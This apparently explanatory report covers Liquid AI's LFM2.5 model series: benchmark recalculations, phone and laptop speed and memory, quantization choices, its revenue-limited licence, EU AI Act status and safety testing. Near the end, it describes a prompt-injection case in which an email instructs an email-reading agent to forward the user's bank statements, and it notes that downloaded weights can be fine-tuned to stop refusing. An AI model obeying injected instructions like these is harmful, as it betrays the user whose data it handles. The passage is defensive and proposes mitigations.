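| Average, recalculated | 7.53 | 8.73 | 7.78 | 7.44 |

Liquid AI reports an average error rate of 9.38 for LFM2-Audio, but the model's eight scores average 8.73. The new model's error rate is therefore about 14% lower than its predecessor's, not the 20% that the reported average implies. Almost all of the improvement comes from earnings calls and parliamentary speeches, and the other results barely changed.

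Matching Whisper is a good result for a model that can also hold a conversation, though only in English. LFM2-Audio's training data included LibriSpeech, so training on similar recordings may have improved its score on that test. Both models get roughly one word in six wrong on meetings, which would matter for the sales-meeting agent that Hasani showed at CES.

Liquid AI had already claimed at launch that LFM2-Audio matched or surpassed Whisper-large-v3, but the launch table also seems to have had a labelling error. Its five scores for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B are identical to the later table's scores for Whisper. If those scores are Whisper's, Whisper averaged 7.15 and LFM2-Audio 7.24, so the two were about equal.

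### An outside test

In the only known outside test of LFM2.5-Audio, a developer timed only five spoken replies after converting the model to ONNX, a format that many programs can run. According to *LFM2.5-Audio-1.5B-ONNX*, the converted model typically produced its first sound after 262 milliseconds, compared with 614 for a reference version that used Mimi's decoder. The converted model took longer in total, 26.7 seconds compared with 20.5, but its replies were about twice as long, so it took 38% less time per word.

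The test changed other software as well as the detokenizer, so its result can't confirm or refute the eightfold claim. It does show how much smaller the gain can be for a user waiting to hear a reply.

### The Japanese version

LFM2.5-Audio-1.5B-JP, released in June 2026, officially supports only Japanese. It alternates between six text tokens and nine audio frames, instead of the 12 frames in the English pattern, so each text token corresponds to 0.12 seconds of speech rather than 0.16. Liquid AI chose the ratio based on statistics on how Japanese splits into tokens.

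For transcription, Liquid AI reports errors per character, since Japanese doesn't put spaces between words:

| Recordings | LFM2.5-Audio-JP | Whisper-large-v3 | ReazonSpeech NeMo v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice 8 | 4.42 | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| JSUT Basic 5000 | 8.07 | 7.1 | 7.4 |
| ReazonSpeech | 24.24 | 14.9 | 11.2 |

The Japanese model does very well on Common Voice, a set of recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud. Liquid AI used Common Voice to train LFM2-Audio, so the Japanese model may also have learned from similar recordings. On ReazonSpeech, which comes from television, its error rate is more than twice that of the specialist model trained on that source. In an app for everyday Japanese speech, the error rate should be closer to the television figure.

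In conversation, the Japanese model is about level with Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. It scores 2.27 out of 5 on one set of spoken questions and 2.12 on another, compared with 2.37 and 2.09 for Qwen. It scores 14% on following spoken instructions, while the Japanese text model released the same day scores 79% on following written ones. The spoken and written tests differ, but the gap is similar to the one in English.

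LFM3's audio models have a new encoder that Liquid AI developed itself. They also run in the standard version of llama.cpp, according to Liquid AI, whereas LFM2.5's audio models need a separate program.

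## How fast are the models, and how much memory do they need?

On the CPU of a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, LFM2.5-1.2B processes 335 prompt tokens per second, generates 70 tokens per second, and uses 719 MB of memory. That is fast enough for a short chat. The speed comes from the older LFM2 design. Google's Gemma 3 1B was faster in most of Liquid AI's own tests.

Liquid AI published its first speed figures at launch and added figures for more devices two weeks later with the Thinking model. Instruct and Thinking have the same architecture, so the figures apply to both. Each test used a prompt of about 1,000 tokens and 100 tokens of output.

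| Device | Runs on | Model | Prefill (tokens/s) | Decode (tokens/s) | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy S25 Ultra | CPU | LFM2.5-1.2B | 335 | 70 | 719 MB |
| Galaxy S25 Ultra | CPU | Qwen3-1.7B | 181 | 40 | 1,306 MB |
| ROG Phone 9 Pro | NPU | LFM2.5-1.2B | 4,391 | 82 | 0.9 GB |
| Ryzen AI 9 HX 370 laptop | CPU | LFM2.5-1.2B | 2,975 | 116 | 856 MB |
| Ryzen AI 9 HX 370 laptop | CPU | Qwen3-1.7B | 2,008 | 62 | 1,465 MB |
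| Ryzen AI 9 HX 370 laptop | NPU | LFM2.5-1.2B | 1,487 | 57 | 1.6 GB |
| Ryzen AI Max 395 | CPU | LFM2.5-1.2B | 6,203 | 235 | 853 MB |
| Apple A19 Pro | CPU, 8-bit | LFM2.5-1.2B | 420 | 64 | 1,128 MB |

The two phones use versions of Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite chip, so their results give a fair idea of how its CPU and NPU compare. On the Ryzen laptop, the NPU is half as fast as the CPU and needs more memory.

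The Thinking model's Hugging Face page advertises 239 tokens per second on an AMD CPU. That is about twice the speed on the ordinary laptop and close to the result for the Ryzen AI Max, a much more powerful chip.

### Why memory bandwidth limits decode

The CPU tests with llama.cpp used a format called Q4_0. It stores each parameter in 4 bits and adds one 16-bit scale for every 32 parameters, which makes 4.5 bits per parameter. Decode reads nearly all of them again for each token, so the Samsung phone's 70 tokens per second requires:

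```
1.17 billion × 4.5 bits / 8      = 0.66 GB per token
0.66 GB × 70 tokens per second   = 46 GB per second
```

*Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (Cai, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that the CPU of a Xiaomi 15, which has the same chip, read from main memory at 57 to 60 GB per second. That would allow at most about 90 tokens per second. LFM2.5 already reaches nearly four-fifths of that, so better code can't speed up decode much more. A large gain would need a smaller model, fewer bits per weight or faster memory.

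A cheaper phone shows the same limit. The LiteRT community converted Instruct to 4-bit and 8-bit versions and ran both on a Pixel 8a's CPU:

```
4-bit:  0.736 GB × 31 tokens per second = 23 GB per second
8-bit:  1.25 GB  × 19 tokens per second = 24 GB per second
```

On the phone, the 4-bit version generates text about 1.7 times as fast as the 8-bit version, but the phone moves almost the same amount of data per second with both. On a Mac with an M4 Max chip, which has far more memory bandwidth, the 8-bit version was slightly faster, at 101 tokens per second against 91. Unpacking 4-bit numbers takes extra work, so the 4-bit version is faster only when memory bandwidth is the bottleneck.

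The parameters also take up most of the memory. Of the 719 MB used on the Samsung phone, the parameters take 658 MB, the KV cache about 14 MB, and everything else roughly 50 MB. A full context would add about 400 MB of cache and bring the total to 1.1 GB. Liquid AI advertises the Thinking model as running in under 1 GB, which is true for the short test but not for the longest inputs.

### What an NPU changes

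Generating or processing a token takes about 2.3 billion arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. The table's speeds therefore correspond to these rates:

| | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| Phone CPU | 0.8 trillion operations/s | 0.16 trillion operations/s |
| Phone NPU | 10 trillion operations/s | 0.19 trillion operations/s |

On the Xiaomi 15, Cai and colleagues measured a peak of 16 trillion 8-bit operations per second in the NPU's matrix unit. Prefill can use much of that capacity, while decode uses about 1% of it and spends most of its time waiting for data. As a result, the NPU is 13 times as fast as the CPU at prefill but only 1.2 times as fast at decode.

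Suppose a user pastes in a 1,000-token email thread and asks for a 200-token reply:

| | Phone CPU | Phone NPU |
|---|---|---|
| Read the prompt | 3.0 s | 0.2 s |
| Write the reply | 2.9 s | 2.4 s |
| Total | 5.8 s | 2.7 s |
| Total with 2,000 tokens of reasoning first | 34.4 s | 27.1 s |

The NPU halves the wait for the plain reply but cuts it by only a fifth when the model reasons first, because reasoning is all decode, which the NPU speeds up less. With reasoning, the first word of the reply appears after about 32 seconds on the CPU and 25 on the NPU. Real waits would be somewhat longer, since decode slows as the context fills. An app also has to load the model first, and the LiteRT community warns that the first load of its converted version of Thinking on a device can take about a minute.

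The NPU's decode speed of 82 tokens per second is surprisingly high. Cai and colleagues tested four NPU programs and generally found decode slower on the NPU than on the CPU. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, reached 70 tokens per second on the Xiaomi 15's CPU but at most 51 on its NPU. They attributed the slower decode partly to the NPU's direct path to main memory, which carried only 39.7 GB per second. That bandwidth would allow LFM2.5 about 60 tokens per second at 4.5 bits per weight.

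Nexa AI's software, which produced the figure of 82, may use a second path that copies data into the NPU's own memory in advance. Cai and colleagues put that path's theoretical limit at 74 GB per second but say it is hard to program. They didn't test Nexa's software or LFM2.5, so the phone NPU figures haven't been independently verified.

Software matters much more on an NPU than on a CPU. With Qwen2.5-1.5B on a OnePlus 15, Qualcomm's GENIE processed 1,464 prompt tokens per second and llama.cpp processed 115, because llama.cpp did not use the NPU's matrix unit. Some programs round the model's intermediate results to save time, which can lower quality. For Llama 3.2 1B, the best version with this rounding had 42% higher perplexity than the model on a CPU. Liquid AI's speed tables include no quality scores for the NPU versions.

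### How much of the speed is new?

On the phone, LFM2.5 is barely faster than LFM2. The *LFM2 Technical Report* gives LFM2-1.2B the same 335 tokens per second in prefill and 69.8 in decode. On the Ryzen laptop, LFM2.5 is 7% faster in prefill and 16% faster in decode. The architecture hasn't changed, so the most likely cause is newer software or different settings.

LFM2.5 leads Qwen3-1.7B partly because it is smaller. On the laptop, its prefill is 1.48 times as fast, about what the difference in size alone would produce. Its other leads are larger, at 1.75 to 1.87 times, so its design also contributes to those.

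The *LFM2 Technical Report* has a wider comparison on a Galaxy S25, with prompts of 1,000 and 4,000 tokens:

| Model | Prefill, 1K | Prefill, 4K | Decode, 1K | Decode, 4K | Decode speed kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-1.2B | 335 | 222 | 69.8 | 55.5 | 80% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 377 | 295 | 67.5 | 67.1 | 99% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 229 | 130 | 54.6 | 37.8 | 69% |
| Granite 4.0 H 1B | 186 | 159 | 46.1 | 44.1 | 96% |
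| Granite 4.0 1B | 147 | 79 | 41.3 | 25.0 | 61% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 140 | 98 | 39.7 | 26.9 | 68% |

Gemma 3 1B is faster on three of the four measures. On the laptop it is faster on all four, with prefill at 3,972 tokens per second against LFM2's 2,784. The launch announcement included Gemma in its quality table, where Gemma did badly, but left it out of the speed table. When Liquid AI released the Thinking model, it claimed "the fastest inference speed and the best quality for its size", but its own December measurements contradict the speed claim.

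The last column, which tests the architecture more directly, shows that LFM2 loses less speed on longer prompts than the models that use full attention in every layer, as its design would predict. But it loses more than Granite's Mamba-2 hybrid or Gemma, which attends only to recent tokens in most layers. The larger KV cache explains only part of LFM2's slowdown. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens adds about 6% to the data read for each token, but decode speed falls by 20%. The rest probably comes from the attention arithmetic and how efficiently llama.cpp runs it on this chip.

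Test settings also affect the ranking. Cai and colleagues reported 70 tokens per second for Llama 3.2 1B, which is well above the 54.6 in the table and matches LFM2.5, but they used a different phone and only 256 tokens. Another setting is flash attention, which computes attention in blocks to reduce memory traffic. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-230M* reports turning it on for a Raspberry Pi 5 and off for the Samsung phone to get the fastest prefill on each.

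In August 2026, Liquid AI made such comparisons easier to check by releasing Pipette, an open-source benchmark suite, together with more than 1,000 measured configurations. Liquid AI's *Introducing Pipette* reports that MiniCPM5-1B was faster than LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct on an iPhone 17 Pro, taking 3.47 seconds to process 2,048 tokens and write 256, compared with 4.12 seconds. LFM2.5 scored nine points higher on MATH-500 at the same quantization.

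Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026) combines Pipette's speeds with its own quality tests. It lists six models that no other model beats on both speed and average score on that iPhone. LFM2.5-1.2B is not one of them, but MiniCPM5-1B and three LFM2.5 models of other sizes are.

Pipette has no NPU results, because no NPU software supported enough of the models. Its speeds are useful only for comparing models on the same device. As Liquid AI's *Limitations and Future Directions* explains, the Android tests run on the CPU and the iPhone tests on the graphics processor, so a difference in speed between the two phones doesn't show which has the better chip.

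### Energy and heat

Liquid AI's speed tables don't include energy. The nearest independent figures are Cai and colleagues' measurements of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a slightly larger model, on a OnePlus 15. Using their energy per token, the email example would take:

| | Prompt | Reply | Total | With 2,000 reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU, llama.cpp | 15 J | 19 J | 34 J | 228 J |
| NPU, GENIE | 6 J | 64 J | 70 J | 710 J |

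A 5,000 mAh phone battery holds about 70,000 joules. On the CPU, a charge would cover roughly 2,000 plain replies or 300 with reasoning, if nothing else, including the screen, used power. The NPU uses less energy than the CPU on the prompt but more than three times as much per generated token. With another program, MLLM, the NPU used slightly less energy than the CPU, but the predictions were noticeably worse. Cai and colleagues estimate that better power settings could cut an NPU's energy use by up to 53%.

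Heat is a bigger problem than battery life for long sessions. In *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026), Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues had Qwen2.5-1.5B write the same long essay 20 times on two phones, with a one-second pause between runs. The iPhone 16 Pro lost about 40% of its peak speed within three runs and settled near 24 tokens per second. The Galaxy S24 Ultra lost about 15% over the 20 runs. In a similar stress test from *EnerInfer* (2026), a phone that started warm and ran at full speed reached its temperature limit after 40 seconds and 690 tokens. At lower clock speeds, it lasted 165 seconds and generated 1,784 tokens.

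The January test on the Samsung phone takes about 4.4 seconds, too short to show this slowdown. Pipette's phone tests are longer, but each phone has a powered cooler clamped to its back. Even with the cooler, the hottest part of a Galaxy S26 Ultra's CPU reaches 105 °C within two to four seconds at full load, according to Liquid AI's *Device conditions*. Liquid AI says to treat the results as laboratory measurements rather than what a user would get. A phone in someone's hand will be slower, especially when the model writes a long reasoning trace.

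### Choosing the software

Developers can run LFM2.5 with most of the common programs for local models:

| Software | Where it fits |
|---|---|
| llama.cpp, using GGUF files | CPUs in phones and computers, also graphics processors |
| MLX | Macs and other Apple devices |
| ONNX Runtime | Apps that have to run on many kinds of hardware |
| vLLM | Servers with a graphics processor |
| LEAP | iPhone and Android apps |
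| NexaSDK and FastFlowLM | Qualcomm and AMD NPUs, respectively |

For most people llama.cpp is the simplest place to start. This command downloads the 4-bit Instruct model and opens a chat with room for 4,096 tokens:

```
llama-cli -hf LiquidAI/LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct-GGUF:Q4_0 -c 4096 \
  --temp 0.1 --top-k 50 --top-p 0.1 --repeat-penalty 1.05
```

The sampling settings are the ones Liquid AI recommends for Instruct, as listed in Unsloth's *Liquid LFM2.5*. Top-k limits the choice to the 50 most likely tokens. Top-p then keeps only the most likely of those, stopping once their combined probability reaches 10%, which often leaves just one token.

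For server use, vLLM's *LiquidAI/LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* recommends a graphics processor with at least 8 GB of memory. The basic command is `vllm serve` followed by the model's name. Adding `--reasoning-parser qwen3` separates the reasoning trace from the answer. For tool use, adding `--tool-call-parser lfm2` and `--enable-auto-tool-choice` converts the model's tool calls into the format most apps expect.

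### Choosing a quantization

On a phone, the main choice is how much quality to give up for speed. The decode limits below assume 60 GB per second of memory bandwidth:

| Format | Bits per parameter | Size of the parameters | Highest possible decode speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4_0 | 4.5 | 0.66 GB | 91 tokens/s |
| Q8_0 | 8.5 | 1.24 GB | 48 tokens/s |
| BF16 (not quantized) | 16 | 2.34 GB | 26 tokens/s |

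Q4_K_M and Q5_K_M fall between the first two. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5 Q4_0* calls Q4_0 the fastest 4-bit format on the hardware it tested, but also the lowest in quality. In August 2026 the company released new Q4_0 files for four models, including 1.2B-Instruct. It trained each quantized model to imitate its full-precision version. This recovered 65.5% of the quality the 1.2B model had lost. That model's new file keeps 97.4% of the full-precision average over seven benchmarks and does better than Q4_K_M.

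Those two percentages also show how much the original file lost:

```
Remaining loss:  100% − 97.4%         = 2.6%
Original loss:   2.6% / (1 − 0.655)   = 7.5%
```

Liquid AI measured the January speeds with the model quantized to 4 bits (Q4_0). It notes that developers usually report benchmark scores for the full-precision version. If the January scores followed that practice, the quality of the model at the published speeds may not match those scores.

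The LiteRT community's small test points the same way. On 100 GSM8K problems, Instruct solved 79 at full precision, 81 at 8 bits and 72 at 4 bits. Thinking solved 81, 77 and 72. With so few problems, only the drop at 4 bits is worth attention, and even that could be partly chance. (Liquid AI's own full GSM8K score for Instruct is much lower, at 64.5%, so the two tests must differ in their prompts or scoring.)

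The retrained Q4_0 file is the obvious choice for running Instruct on a phone. Thinking and the Japanese models weren't among the four that Liquid AI retrained, so Q4_K_M or Q5_K_M is safer for them, though slightly slower. On a computer with plenty of memory bandwidth, there is little reason to go below 8 bits.

### What goes wrong

**Long contexts.** The model accepts 32,768 tokens, but a phone CPU takes a long time to read them. At the 222 tokens per second measured for LFM2-1.2B with a 4,000-token prompt, a full context would take about two and a half minutes, and the actual time would be longer because the rate would drop. An NPU should help a lot. Decoding also slows as the context grows. FastFlowLM's *Performance and Efficiency Benchmarks* shows LFM2-1.2B falling from 41.5 tokens per second at 1,000 tokens to 28 at 32,000 on an AMD NPU. In some programs, a higher context limit slows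 the model even if the user never fills the context. In Google's LiteRT-LM, raising the limit from 1,024 tokens to 4,096 cut Instruct's speed on the Mac from 101 to 77 tokens per second.

A chat template is the layout, with special markers, that shows the model where each turn begins and ends and which tools it can use. If an app uses a different layout from the one used in training, the model still answers, but less well. The software company NobodyWho published its own copy of the files, *LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct GGUF*, with identical parameters and a corrected template for tool calls. Artificial Analysis lists related faults, such as mobile software that loses one of several simultaneous tool calls and server settings that silently divide the context between users.

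If an app limits the output to a few hundred tokens, the Thinking model may stop before it reaches an answer. vLLM advises against setting any limit, and the LiteRT community suggests at least 2,048 tokens. On a phone, though, users will only wait so long. The later LFM2.5-2.6B's score fell from 63 points to 38 when Artificial Analysis limited each model to what it could generate in a minute on an iPhone 17 Pro. Instruct is the better choice for apps that can't keep users waiting.

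The standard LiteRT converter corrupted the first token of nearly every LFM2.5 reply. The model's convolutions need the last few tokens of the prompt to produce the next one, but the converter saved blank padding instead whenever the prompt didn't fill its slot exactly. The LiteRT community fixed this in its own files. Converters written for ordinary transformers don't have to handle this kind of stored state, so anyone converting LFM2.5 should compare the converted model's output with the original's, using prompts of several lengths.

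## What does the licence allow, and what safeguards come with the weights?

The licence lets only companies with less than $10 million in annual revenue use LFM2.5 commercially for free, but it doesn't ban any particular kind of use. Anyone who downloads the weights (the model's parameters) can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and Liquid AI has no technical way to prevent this.

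### The $10 million limit

At launch, Liquid AI told developers they could use the models "without restrictions." Liquid AI's *LFM License* gives the actual terms, the LFM Open License v1.0. They are almost the same as the Apache License 2.0, a common open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute a work if they keep its notices. The main addition is a revenue limit on commercial use, which the licence defines as any use for "direct or indirect commercial advantage or monetary compensation."

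The licence's revenue limit applies to all of a company's revenue, not only what it earns from the model. A furniture maker with $50 million in sales would need a paid licence even to sort its email with Instruct, while a free app with ten million users and $1 million in advertising revenue would not.

Liquid AI says it set no limit on the number of users because it wants to encourage free use for research and projects, including projects with many non-paying users. It also wants to be able to charge enterprises and projects that earn a lot from its models. Larger companies have to ask its sales team for a price, or they can use rival models such as Qwen3 and Granite 4.0, which are available under the ordinary Apache licence.

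The licence doesn't specify which year's revenue counts, and this matters to a company growing past the limit. It has no exception for research inside large companies, and corporate research usually aims at a commercial advantage. But Liquid AI's guide to the licence, updated in October 2026, permits internal research, testing and evaluation without a commercial licence. A large company that tests LFM2.5 for free is therefore relying more on Liquid AI's interpretation than on the licence's wording.

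Charities, universities and similar non-profits are exempt from the revenue limit, but only for non-commercial or research purposes, which the licence defines as involving no commercial use. The limit never applied to non-commercial use, so the exemption adds little. A university with $1 billion in revenue can study the model for free, but it would need a paid licence to sell a tutoring app built on it. Liquid AI's *Build with Liquid* describes the exemption more broadly, with research, education and non-profit use "always free, with no revenue limit", but it applies the limit to for-profit schools that use the models commercially.

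### A start-up owned by a large group

The licence counts a company together with every entity that controls it, that it controls, or that is under the same control. Control includes owning at least 50% of the shares or having the power to direct management. Apache 2.0 defines this the same way, but the definition matters much more in a licence with a revenue limit.

Here is how it would apply to a start-up with $1 million in revenue:

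| Who owns the start-up | Revenue that counts | Free commercial use? |
|---|---|---|
| Its founders, who control no other company | $1 million | Yes |
| A group with $5 billion in revenue owns 60% | Over $5 billion | No |
| The same group owns 20% and can't direct the management | $1 million | Probably |
| A fund owns 50% of it and 50% of a company with $9.5 million in revenue | At least $10.5 million | No |

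The third answer is uncertain because the definition of control also includes "beneficial ownership" without giving a percentage. In the last case, neither company reaches the limit alone, but both lose the right to free commercial use.

Selling to large customers is a problem even for an independent start-up. Suppose it sells a bank an invoice reader that runs LFM2.5-VL on the bank's own computers. The start-up's revenue may be low enough for it to sell the product, but whether the bank may use it depends on the bank's own revenue. The bank would need its own licence from Liquid AI, unless the start-up had negotiated one that covered its customers.

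Developers own the changes they make to a model. They can keep a fine-tuned version private or release it under their own terms, as long as they comply with Liquid AI's too. The revenue limit also covers derived models, so if a large company buys a start-up, the start-up still owns its fine-tuned version but can no longer use it commercially without paying Liquid AI.

The licence is perpetual and irrevocable for users who comply with its terms. Any breach, however small, ends it immediately, and the user must then stop using the model and everything derived from it and delete their copies. Even sharing a fine-tune without a copy of the licence would end it. Apache 2.0 has no general clause of this kind.

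### Training another model on LFM2.5's answers

A company with $200 million in revenue would need a paid licence to have LFM2.5 write a million reasoning traces and then train its own model on them. It would need the licence just for running LFM2.5 for commercial advantage, even though the new model would contain none of LFM2.5's parameters.

A user raised a similar case in a Hugging Face discussion of Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-2.6B*. The user had generated reasoning traces while interning at a company that was probably over the limit. According to the reply, if the intern had generated the traces as part of that work, the company would need a commercial licence to use them for anything except research or testing.

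The licence is less clear when one company generates the traces and another trains on them. A start-up under the limit could publish its traces, and a large company could train on them without running LFM2.5. The licence covers the model and works derived from it but doesn't mention the model's outputs. Whether the large company's model would count as a derived work is an open legal question.

### How open are the models?

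LFM2.5 is not open source by the usual definition. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains that definition, doesn't accept licences that discriminate against groups of users or fields of activity, and gives business as an example. Liquid AI still describes its releases as open-sourced on its pricing page, but "open-weight", the term it used in January, is more accurate.

In 2024 the OSI published a separate definition for AI, which also covers how developers made a system. LFM2.5-1.2B meets one of its four main requirements:

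| The OSI's definition requires | LFM2.5-1.2B |
|---|---|
| Freedom to use, study, change and share the system for any purpose | Not for commercial use by larger companies |
| The parameters | Published, including those of the Base model |
| The code used to train and run the system | Code to run it is public, training code withheld |
| Enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a similar system | Contents of the 28 trillion tokens undisclosed |

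Publishing the Base model makes LFM2.5-1.2B more open than some of Liquid AI's other releases. The European Open Source AI Index rates how much developers disclose about their models. For LFM2-24B-A2B, a larger model from February 2026, it found the finished model's parameters but no base model parameters, training data, training code or datasheet (a document describing a dataset). The model card described the architecture and training approach but not the data sources or the risks of using the model. The index also credited Liquid AI with documenting the architecture in its technical report.

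The code Liquid AI released for Antidoom covers only a small part of the training process. Without the rest, outsiders can't repeat the training or check whether benchmark questions or copyrighted books were in the data. They can still study the finished model in detail, which they can't do with a model available only through a company's servers.

### Is LFM2.5 a general-purpose model under EU law?

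By a simple calculation, LFM2.5-1.2B is over the European Union's indicative threshold for a general-purpose AI model, while LFM2-1.2B, which is the same size, is under it. The EU's AI Act requires companies that release general-purpose models in the EU to document them. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is probably general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, still gave 10^23 as the threshold in July 2026.

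The guidelines include an approximation for language models:

```
training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

LFM2-1.2B:    6 × 1.17 billion × 11 trillion = 0.77 × 10^23
LFM2.5-1.2B:  6 × 1.17 billion × 28 trillion = 1.97 × 10^23
```

The 6 comes from the two operations each parameter needs to process a token, plus about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. The 11 trillion tokens for LFM2 include its mid-training. A model of this size crosses the threshold at about 14 trillion tokens, so LFM2.5 crosses it because of its longer pretraining.

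The same formula gives these results for two later models in the series:

| Model | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Over 10^23? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-350M | 28 trillion | 0.6 × 10^23 | No |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | About 34 trillion | 5.3 × 10^23 | Yes |

The formula is meant for ordinary transformers. It omits the arithmetic attention uses to compare tokens, which adds only a few percent at the 4,096-token context used to pretrain LFM2. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%. The figure for LFM2.5-1.2B would still be 1.4 × 10^23 if it were 30% lower, but a 30% increase would put LFM2-1.2B almost exactly at the threshold.

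Whether LFM2 is over the threshold also depends on how the Commission would treat distillation. A teacher with 7 billion parameters would need about 2 × 7 billion × 10 trillion = 1.4 × 10^23 operations to process the pretraining text, more than the student's training took. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train a teacher but don't specifically mention the compute used to run one. If running the teacher counts, LFM2-1.2B is over the threshold too.

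The threshold is only a guide. A model above it doesn't count if it can do only a narrow range of tasks, such as transcribing speech. That exception is unlikely to apply to LFM2.5-1.2B, because Liquid AI recommends it for general use.

### Would the open-source exemption apply?

The AI Act excuses providers of free and open-source models from some of its duties, but the European Commission's guidelines suggest that Liquid AI's licence wouldn't qualify. The guidelines rule out licences that restrict who can use a model or charge for its use, including through limits based on the number of users or separate licences for particular commercial uses. They also treat a model as monetised if it is free for academics but not for commercial use or use "over a certain scale." They don't mention revenue limits by name, but Liquid AI's limit has the same effect.

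The exemption would make a difference to three of the five main duties:

| Duty | With the exemption | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to developers who build on the model | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes |
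| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |

If LFM2.5-1.2B is a general-purpose model, these duties have applied since its release in January 2026. The European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Models released before August 2, 2025, such as the original LFM2-1.2B, have until August 2027 to comply.

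This comparison uses an estimate and non-binding guidance, so it does not show that Liquid AI has broken any rule. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the Commission assesses models case by case.

Developers who fine-tune LFM2.5 are very unlikely to take on these duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they do so only if their changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For LFM2.5-1.2B, that would mean training on more than 9 trillion tokens. A large fine-tuning run on 10 billion tokens would use about a thousandth of that.

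The Act's safety rules, which include adversarial testing and reporting serious incidents, apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk if a model took more than 10^25 operations to train, about 50 times the estimate for LFM2.5-1.2B. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold, but only if their capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The rules therefore leave the safety testing of a model like LFM2.5 largely to Liquid AI and the developers who use it.

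### Refusals and safety tests

The *LFM2 Technical Report* says that Liquid AI removed examples containing "refusal patterns or unhelpful responses" from the model's fine-tuning data, whereas many developers include examples of refusals to train their models to refuse harmful requests.

There are good reasons to filter out refusals, since training data often contains needless ones, and a small model can learn to reject harmless requests that merely resemble dangerous ones. But a filter that looks for stock phrases would remove "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" even when the user had asked for a bomb. If it also removed admissions of ignorance, it may have made hallucination worse.

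LFM2 may still refuse some requests despite the filter, because a model can learn refusals from its pretraining text or from preference training. Liquid AI used further filters against undesirable behaviour in preference training, but gives no details. For LFM2.5, it hasn't disclosed the fine-tuning data or the reinforcement learning rewards, so it is unknown whether the newer models were trained in when to refuse.

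The audio models have the clearest published results. LFM2-Audio refused all but six of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench (98.85%). LFM2.5-Audio's average on VoiceBench, which includes the same requests in spoken form, implies that it refused about 99%.

Those scores are high, but AdvBench is an easy test because its requests are blunt and have been public since 2023. The test doesn't include jailbreaks, which disguise a request or trick the model into answering it. It also has no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. The scores don't carry over to Instruct or Thinking, which had different training after the Base model.

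None of the text benchmarks in the January announcement measures refusals or resistance to jailbreaks. Liquid AI advises against using the text models for knowledge-intensive tasks and programming, but that advice is about mistakes, not misuse. A developer choosing Instruct for a children's app, for example, should test how the model responds to dangerous or sexual requests before releasing the app. The test should use the app's quantized file and system prompt, since either could change the answers.

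### After the download

When LFM2.5 runs on a user's device, Liquid AI can't filter requests, block abusive users or replace the model if it finds a problem, as a company can when it runs a model on its own servers. Liquid AI doesn't see the prompts, and it can't recall a copy that someone has already saved. It can publish a better version, but users have to choose to install it.

This table assumes that the developer is within the revenue limit:

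| Action | Technically possible? | Permitted by the licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model offline indefinitely | Yes | Yes |
| Quantize it or merge it with other models | Yes | Yes |
| Sell an app that contains it | Yes | Yes, with the licence and notices included |
| Fine-tune it to stop refusing | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tune the audio model on someone's voice | Yes | Yes, though other laws may forbid it |
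| Use Liquid AI's branding | Yes | No, beyond stating that the product uses its models |
| Repeat the original training | No, without the data and code | – |

The licence includes no warranty and excludes nearly all of Liquid AI's liability, so the developer is responsible for deciding whether the model is suitable. The developer also has to supply any safeguards around the model. A second model that checks requests and answers would take up memory and time on the phone. A determined user could also remove it from a device they control, so it would protect ordinary users from bad answers better than it would stop deliberate misuse.

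Agents need different protection, because their mistakes can have effects outside the app. An agent that reads email might receive a message with instructions to forward the user's bank statements to a stranger. LFM2.5's greatest strength is following instructions, and it may not distinguish the user's instructions from those in the message. None of the text benchmarks in the January announcement tests whether it can. A developer can limit the damage by giving the agent access to only a few tools and having the app, not the model, ask the user for approval before the agent sends or deletes anything.

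In the EU, app makers also have legal duties regardless of the model's size. Mayer Brown reports that apps that talk to people must tell them they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. From December 2, 2026, AI-generated content, including speech, must carry a machine-readable mark. The Commission's guidance allows a possible exception for speech heard live, if marking it isn't technically feasible and listeners know it comes from an AI.

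An AI agent must also disclose whom it acts for. Hasani's sales-meeting agent would have to tell the other participants that it was an AI and whom it represented.

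## How did the series grow, and what replaced it?

After January, Liquid AI added LFM2.5 models as small as 230 million parameters and as large as 24 billion, and trained the larger ones to work as agents. The last in the series, LFM2.5-24B-A2B, came out on October 13, 2026. LFM3 followed two weeks later with a redesigned architecture. By Liquid AI's own scores, LFM3's 1.7-billion-parameter text model beats LFM2.5-24B-A2B on several agent tests.

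The first addition was LFM2.5-350M in March. Four more general text models followed:

| Model | Released | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Context (tokens) | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | May 2026 | 8.3 billion, 1.5 billion active | 38 trillion | 128,000 | Tool use and personal assistants |
| LFM2.5-230M | June 2026 | 230 million | 19 trillion | About 32,000 | Data extraction and simple agent tasks |
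| LFM2.5-2.6B | August 2026 | 2.69 billion | About 34 trillion | 131,072 | High-volume agents on phones and computers |
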